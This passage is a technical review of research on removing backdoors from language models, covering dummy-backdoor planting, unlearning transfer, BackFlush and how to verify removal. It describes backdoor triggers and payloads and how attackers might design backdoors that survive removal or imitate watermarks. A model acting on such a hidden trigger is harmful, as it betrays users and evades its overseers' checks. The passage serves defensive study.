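Restoring an earlier version fails when no clean version exists, for instance because the backdoor came with the base model. For example, Gaperon is a family of open English and French models whose developers deliberately included language-switching backdoors in the pretraining data. A company that fine-tuned a Gaperon model could not remove these backdoors by restoring its own backups. It would have to switch to another base model or try to remove the backdoors from its existing weights.

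### Planting a dummy backdoor

A defender can't train a model to ignore an unknown trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) suggest planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, the dummy, and then training it away. If both backdoors rely on the same mechanism inside the model, removing the dummy should also weaken the unknown one.

The researchers first tested whether backdoors do share machinery. They measured how much a trigger t changes the model's activations at layer ℓ, averaged over a set D of 50 requests:

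$$
\mathrm{TAC}_{\ell}(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_{\ell}(g(x,t))-h_{\ell}(x)\big]
$$

Here h_ℓ(x) is the activations for the request x, and g(x,t) is the same request with the trigger t added. For pairs of backdoors that both made the model comply with harmful requests, the cosine similarity in the middle and later layers was between 0.8 and 1.0 when the two triggers were of the same kind, such as two literary styles, and often between 0.6 and 0.8 when they were of different kinds.

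The two backdoors might cause similar changes only because they produce similar answers, so the researchers also tested a jailbreak string that produced nearly the same answers without any backdoor. The backdoors' changes resembled each other more than they resembled the jailbreak's, though this comparison used only 16 requests. Independent support comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that different backdoors activate some of the same features.

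The defence itself has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain a made-up word, each paired with a harmful answer. Add 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model does not simply stop refusing.
2. Fine-tune it again on 200 harmful requests that contain the made-up word, this time paired with refusals.

Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. The unknown triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The attacker's data had 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones. That share of about 1% is closer to the telephone company's 0.5% than the shares in most research on removal or detection. The quality score in the table is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 10, of the model's ordinary answers.

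| Model | Unknown trigger | Attack success, before → after | Quality score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Random string | 84% → 1% | 5.30 → 5.44 |
| | Shakespearean style | 93% → 7% | 5.21 → 5.42 |
| | Sentence structure | 78% → 2% | 5.04 → 5.19 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Random string | 85% → 1% | 5.22 → 5.09 |
| | Shakespearean style | 88% → 3% | 5.05 → 5.19 |
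| | Sentence structure | 75% → 1% | 5.16 → 5.34 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Random string | 78% → 0% | 4.63 → 4.04 |
| | Shakespearean style | 87% → 1% | 4.58 → 4.04 |
| | Sentence structure | 55% → 0% | 4.60 → 4.16 |

Planting the dummy first makes a difference. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on refusals alone, the attacks still succeeded 58%, 88% and 24% of the time, so the second step doesn't work just by teaching the model to refuse more.

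They also tested two earlier methods on the Llama models. BEEAR (2024) searches for a disturbance in a middle layer that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", then trains the model to answer safely despite it. It left success rates of 8%, 59% and 16%, and in the first case it reduced the quality score to 1.59. CROW (2025) trains each layer's activations to stay close to those of the layer before, even when the input is slightly disturbed. It left success rates between 76% and 91%. They were testing rivals' methods, mostly with default settings, so both might do better with tuning.

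Iwahana and colleagues describe the loss of quality as insubstantial. That fits the results for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral lost about a tenth of its score in every case. It is unclear how much of that loss came from removing the backdoor and how much from the extra training. *TARE* (2026) recommends measuring a never-poisoned twin of the model before judging how much a defence harms performance. Applying the same two steps to such a twin would separate the two effects.

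A twin would also help in interpreting the Shakespearean results. Before anyone planted a dummy, the backdoored models already complied with 72% to 86% of harmful requests rewritten in the style of the Bible, including the models whose trigger was a random string. Some of the 87% to 93% success with Shakespearean style may therefore come from a general weakness to archaic language. It may also come from the measurement, which counts every answer without typical refusal words as a success.

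In one of the additional tests, which is closer to the telephone company's problem, the payload was a wrong answer to a mathematics question. With the unknown trigger present, the Llama model got 2% of answers right before the dummy was removed and 70.5% afterwards, compared with 72% without a trigger. Mistral recovered too, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 53.5% to 45.5%.

### Retraining on data that may still be poisoned

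A company that retrains can use the same idea to guard against poisoned examples it has overlooked. It mixes the dummy examples into its training data, trains as usual, and then removes the dummy. When Iwahana and colleagues tested this version, the unknown backdoors ended at 3% or less in all nine combinations of model and trigger. The quality score rose slightly during the removal step, even for Mistral.

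Mahmoud and colleagues tested a different kind of safeguard, called concept ablation fine-tuning. During training, it suppresses features that different backdoors share, so that a new backdoor cannot easily use them. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, a backdoor for harmful requests succeeded 95% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, but only 3% of the time with this method. In the smallest Gemma model, however, the success rate of a backdoor for dangerous advice fell only from 32% to 29%, and backdoors involving refusals were generally harder to suppress. The method needs a sparse autoencoder for the model. Because it works by preventing a backdoor from forming, it suits the telephone company's retraining run better than the repair of its June checkpoints.

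### When the defender doesn't know the payload

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the backdoor makes the model do, but not what triggers it. To test how much this assumption matters, they took models with an unknown backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests, and planted a dummy backdoor that made them insult the user.

| Model | Dummy's success, before → after | Unknown backdoor's success, before → after |
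|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 100% → 1% | 80% → 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 99.5% → 2% | 83% → 48% |
| Mistral | 100% → 0.5% | 83% → 84% |

The dummy backdoor disappeared from all three models, but the unknown one remained. The researchers suggest planting several dummies with different payloads and removing them together, but warn that this might take more resources and harm normal performance. The possible payloads are endless, though, and the telephone company would have had to think of false contact details as one of them.

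*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports more success for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload. The paper covers 115 experiments on one model, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, working as an agent. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses, languages and formal style, and the payloads were actions such as deleting a file or transferring money.

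Huang and colleagues found that planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, even before the defender's backdoor was unlearned. In some of their other experiments, the attacker's trigger survived but now set off the defender's payload. In Iwahana and colleagues' main tests, planting the defender's backdoor barely changed the original backdoor's success rate. A defender who uses this method should therefore keep the model isolated until the planted backdoor has been unlearned.

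Two ways to remove a backdoor with a known trigger are to train the agent to ignore the trigger and do the user's task, or to train it to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action. The original backdoor's rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first approach and in 14 of 18 with the second. Training the agent to ignore the trigger reduced its success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

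The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues' payloads were all hostile tool calls, and each agent first produced a fixed phrase to signal that it had recognised the trigger. Those backdoors were probably more similar to one another than an insult is to instructions for something dangerous.

### Unlearning one trigger to remove others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied how removing one backdoor from a model affects the others. Their eight payloads switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, changed it to capital or lower-case letters, or replaced it with one of two fixed sentences. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The researchers planted the backdoors in Qwen and Llama models by continuing their pretraining, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. To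 remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the examples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the original continuation.

In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so further training alone does not explain the suppression. But the two backdoors that produce fixed sentences survived the removal of nearly every other backdoor, with an average success rate close to 100%, and removing one did not reliably remove the other. Removing other backdoors may therefore not remove the telephone company's, whose payload is also a fixed piece of text, although the attacker's address appears inside an otherwise normal reply.

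To explain the difference, the researchers compared how two removals changed the model. For each component ℓ of the model, they measured the average change in activations on a set D_b of texts containing the trigger of backdoor b. They did this once after removing b itself and once after removing another backdoor b′, and added up the differences:

$$
\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_{\ell}\Big|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}(D_b)-\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}(D_b)\Big|
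$$

When this distance was small, removing b′ usually removed b as well. The rank correlation between the distance and b's remaining success rate averaged 0.93 for the larger Llama model, where 1 would be a perfect match. This probably overstates the relationship, because it includes many steps from the same training runs, and both quantities tend to fall as a successful removal proceeds. Calculating the distance requires the trigger, so it can't help against an unknown backdoor.

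Transfer also worked in the larger Gaperon model, whose French and German backdoors came from the original pretraining. Removing either one removed the other. This is encouraging for a company whose base model is backdoored, but all the main tests used triggers of the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of odd words. When the researchers replaced one three-word trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor.

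### BackFlush and purification

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, plant harmless material instead of a backdoor. They train the suspect model on science questions together with clean data for its normal task, then make it unlearn the science questions, and report that existing backdoors disappear too. One version unlearns by raising the loss on the science questions. The other turns the model's internal representation h of them towards the opposite of its starting value:

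$$
L_{\text{rotate}}=1-\cos\big(h,\,-h_{\text{start}}\big)
$$

The second version worked better. On three models, it reduced the attack success rate from 93–99% to less than 1%, while perplexity on simple stories rose modestly, for instance from 5.73 to 6.39. The first version reduced the success rate to 1–2% but raised perplexity to 9–11.

If harmless science questions are enough, the defender doesn't need to guess the payload, and the mechanisms that backdoors share can't fully explain the result. The experiments don't rule out a simpler explanation. Both steps also train the model on clean data for its normal task, and ordinary clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor on its own. The researchers compared their method with seven other defences, but not with training on the same clean data alone. They also describe two of the three models as having about a billion weights in one place and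 7 or 8 billion in another, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

The "knowledge-free" method requires no knowledge of the trigger or payload, but the defender does need a clean baseline model. The method's first stage decides whether a model is backdoored by testing whether that model learns a new backdoor more easily than the baseline does.

Li and Kim's earlier method, presented at ICLR 2026 in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, works more directly on the weights. According to Iwahana and colleagues, the defender plants several artificial backdoors, looks for channels inside the layers that all the backdoors change in the same way, and suppresses those channels. Iwahana and colleagues' own method does not try to locate these shared channels.

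| Method | What the defender needs | What the researchers tested | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | The kind of payload | Three kinds of trigger; models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights | Attack success from 78% to 0% | From 83% to 84%, with the wrong kind of payload |
| Planting and unlearning in agents (Huang and colleagues) | Neither trigger nor payload | 115 experiments on one 8-billion-weight model | Below 5% in 21 of 22 runs | Below 5% in 14 of 18 runs |
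| Unlearning one backdoor (Bouger and colleagues) | One known trigger in the model | Eight payloads; six models with 1 to 8 billion weights | One language backdoor removed the other | Fixed sentences stayed close to 100% |
| BackFlush (Rachapudi and colleagues) | Clean data, and a clean model for the detection stage | Four kinds of trigger; three models | From 99% to 0.1% | From 96% to 4% |

The teams used different models, payloads and definitions of success, so the rows aren't a ranking. BEEAR, for example, left success rates of 30% to 33% in Rachapudi and colleagues' tests and 8% to 59% in Iwahana and colleagues' tests.

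### Attackers who know the defence

Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who designs a backdoor to survive it. They argue that this would be difficult because a defender who receives a finished model chooses the dummy after the attacker has planted the backdoor. But the attacker doesn't need to know the exact dummy, since a backdoor that changes the model's activations in an unusual way might share little with any dummy the defender is likely to choose. Bouger and colleagues warn that their findings could guide such a design. Rachapudi and colleagues also report no test against an attacker of this kind.

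Huang and colleagues tested a simple countermeasure for attackers, planting up to four backdoors in the same model. Planting the defender's backdoor then erased only about 36% of them, compared with 56% when there was one. Unlearning the defender's backdoor still brought the attacker's backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases, but an attacker needs only one to survive.

BackFlush may have a weakness of its own, because it is designed to preserve watermarks, which owners put into a model to prove that it is theirs. The paper describes a watermark as a secret trigger with a fixed response, built in the same way as a backdoor. A method that removes backdoors but keeps the watermark working evidently leaves some triggered behaviour in place, so an attacker could try to build a backdoor that resembles a watermark.

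These countermeasures are mainly available to a dishonest supplier, not to a thief who can only alter 50 dialogues.

### Checking that the backdoor is gone

After using one of these methods, a defender can easily test the dummy trigger they planted. A low success rate shows that the second training step worked on the dummy, but it is poor evidence that the attacker's backdoor is gone. In the tests with mismatched payloads, the dummy's success rate fell to 2% or less, while the attacker's backdoor still worked 48% to 84% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' 40 unlearning runs, the dummy's success rate never ended above 2%, but in five of them the attacker's backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time.

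Treatment may also hide the backdoor instead of removing it. Huang and colleagues translated the activations of one treated agent into words. The agent behaved normally when given the original trigger, but its middle layers still contained traces of recognising it. Recognising a trigger does no harm by itself, but later training could reconnect that recognition to the payload, much as the backdoors suppressed by pirate training came back when the models were retrained to write normally. Iwahana, Bouger, Rachapudi and their colleagues all measured success at the end of removal, so their results don't show whether the backdoors would return after more fine-tuning.

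A low attack success rate is also uncertain when it comes from few tests. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 requests for each main result, so 1% means one success. Even zero successes in 99 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a 3% rate, an attacker who can send the trigger a hundred times would probably succeed at least once.

A defender who never learns the trigger can still test the removal method on other backdoors. Suppose the telephone company asks an outside team to plant 20 backdoors, with varied triggers and payloads, in copies of its suspect model. Staff who know nothing about them apply the removal method, continue with a few weeks of normal fine-tuning, and return the models. The outside team then tries each trigger. If none of the 20 works, the company can be 95% confident that the method fails on fewer than about 14% of backdoors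 like these. But the real backdoor may be unlike them. It would also have been in the model for longer, and an attacker may have chosen it to survive removal.

The company can also check its retrained assistant without guessing a trigger. If the digest of the 1 June checkpoint matches the one recorded that day, and staff have accounted for every dialogue in the new training set, the company has good reason to believe that the attacker's 50 dialogues did not influence the new weights. This check covers only the June theft.
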